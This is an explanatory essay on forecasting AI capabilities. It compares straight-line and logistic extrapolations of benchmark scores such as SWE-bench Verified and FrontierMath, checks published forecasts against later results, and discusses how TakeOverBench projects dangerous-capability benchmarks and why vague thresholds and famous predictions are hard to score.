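SWE-bench Verified now has a long enough record to compare ways of extrapolating. Take its scores of 22 percent in early April 2024 and 53 percent in late October, about seven months later. A straight line through them rises 4.4 points a month. A logistic curve that levels off at a maximum score *L* has the form

score = *L* ÷ (1 + e^(−(*a* + *bt*)))

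where *t* is the time in months and the two scores determine *a* and *b*. The forecaster has to choose *L*. The natural choice is 100 percent, but OpenAI's audit later implied that faulty problems might limit scores to about 84 percent. Epoch AI cites analyses that put the share of faulty problems at only 5 to 10 percent, which suggests a maximum of about 92.

| Curve | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | Early April 2026 | Reaches 90% |
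|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 62% | 115% | 128% | July 2025 |
| Logistic, maximum 100% | 63% | 95% | 97% | September 2025 |
| Logistic, maximum 92% | 62% | 89% | 90% | March 2026 |
| Logistic, maximum 84% | 61% | 82% | 83% | Never |
| Actual score | 72% | 81% | 94% | April 2026 |

The logistic curves avoid impossible scores. But at the end of 2024 all four forecasts were within two points of one another, no more than the chance error in a score on 500 problems, so early scores could not have shown which maximum was right. The forecasts of when scores would reach 90 percent range from July 2025 to never.

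A curve could make one accurate forecast and still have too low a maximum. At the end of 2025, the curve with a maximum of 84 percent was only one point off and looked like the best of the four. About three months later, Claude Mythos Preview scored 94 percent, exceeding both that maximum and the 92 percent maximum of another curve, which had predicted almost exactly when scores would reach 90 percent.

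On FrontierMath, by contrast, both methods gave forecasts that were too low. The best score was about 24 percent at the end of 2024 and 41 percent a year later. From those two points, a straight line gives 53 percent for September 2026, and a logistic curve with a maximum of 100 gives 55 percent. The actual score was 94 percent. Part of the rise came from corrections to faulty problems, and the rest came from faster progress, which neither curve allows for.

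More elaborate methods help somewhat. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) tested six forecasting methods on the past scores of 38 models. Predicting scores directly from release dates gave a typical error of 12.5 percentage points for the best models. Predicting a general measure of ability first, then using it to predict scores, cut the error to 8 to 10 points. Some of these tests covered only two months, so they are weak evidence about the accuracy of forecasts over several years.

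Pimpale and colleagues then forecast future scores, and many of those forecasts can now be checked. They expected the best agents to score 87 percent on SWE-bench Verified and 66 percent on Cybench in January 2026. At the end of 2025, the scores were 81 and 82 percent, respectively. They expected models to reach 90 percent on SWE-bench Verified around March 2026, and models did so a month later. On RE-Bench, they expected a score of 0.73 without much effort to get the best out of the models, and human-expert level around December 2026. The best result was already 1.13 in December 2025, though it covered only five of the seven tasks. They had warned that reasoning models might bring faster progress than they forecast.

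### TakeOverBench

TakeOverBench, a public website, applies this kind of extrapolation to nine benchmarks related to dangerous capabilities, including hacking, persuasion, self-copying and the development of chemical and biological weapons. It fits logistic curves to past record scores if a benchmark has a maximum score, and exponential curves if it doesn't. Each projection starts from the latest record.

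A projection is only as current as that record. In about March 2026 the website listed 55 percent for Cybench, from Claude Sonnet 4.5, although AI Digest had used 82 percent as the result for the end of 2025. The two figures may come from different testing conditions, but a curve that starts at 55 will give a much later date than one that starts at 82. Three of the nine benchmarks had no new high score for 13 months, and the flat line doesn't show whether models had stopped improving or people had stopped testing them.

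The curves predict when scores will approach the top of a benchmark, if the assumed shape and maximum are right, but not when a model will become dangerous. On the Virology Capabilities Test, the record rose from o3's 43.8 percent in April 2025 to Claude Opus 4.5's 48 percent that November. At that pace, the record would take about seven more years to reach 100 percent, though models had already outscored most expert virologists.

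The website also gave Opus 4.5 a score of 12 percent for long-horizon planning, probably because the model's time horizon of 293 minutes is 12 percent of a 40-hour week. At one doubling every 3.6 months, time horizons would reach 40 hours in about 11 months, and METR reported models with horizons of roughly a working week one year after Opus 4.5 came out. A reader who took the score to mean that 88 percent of the distance remained might have expected this to take longer.

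### Famous forecasts and vague thresholds

Public predictions about AI give a different impression from the surveys. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 11 predictions that it calls the loudest. By September, five had come due and only one was right, the prediction of a gold medal at the mathematical olympiad. The other four overestimated how quickly AI would advance, and included claims that it would make radiologists obsolete and that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025.

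Bold predictions with near dates attract attention, so a list of famous forecasts will contain many that were too early. Few people remember that superforecasters gave the gold medal a 2.3 percent chance. Such a list is therefore good evidence about the predictions that reach the news, but weak evidence about forecasters in general.

Timing creates the opposite bias among long-range forecasts. The researchers' forecast that AI would solve a great mathematical problem around 2054 could be proved too late in 2026, but it couldn't be proved too early until 2054. The same is true of the virologists' dates. Nearly all distant forecasts that have already failed will therefore be underestimates of AI progress, even if forecasters as a group lean neither way. Forecasts for questions with a fixed date, like AI Digest's, avoid this bias. They also had smaller errors, partly because they looked only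 a year ahead.

The score also depends on how the predictions are averaged. The AI Futures Project's figure of 65 percent is an average across categories of prediction. Averaging the 15 individual predictions gives a higher figure, 75 percent, because seven of them concern computing power, where progress was mostly on pace. The forecasters had reasons for preferring the lower figure, but they chose it after seeing the results.

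Forecasts about vague thresholds may never be possible to score. *AI and Biological Risk* predicted that in late 2025 models would be able to support novices in acquiring known biological weapons, and that in late 2026 they would be able to support experts in developing novel ones. The paper acknowledges that it is hard to say what "significant support" would mean. The late 2025 forecast could be right by Epoch AI's reading of GPT-5.2, and there is no laboratory trial of that model to contradict it.

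The same post, written after GPT-5 came out in August 2025, quotes odds of 37 percent that Anthropic would announce an ASL-3 model by the end of the year. But Anthropic had already released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution. The odds may have been out of date, or forecasters may have doubted that a precautionary release counted as announcing an ASL-3 model.

Williams and colleagues avoided much of this vagueness by defining some capabilities as trial results, such as AI enabling 10 percent of non-experts to synthesise influenza virus. Such a forecast can be clearly judged right or wrong, but only if someone runs the trial.
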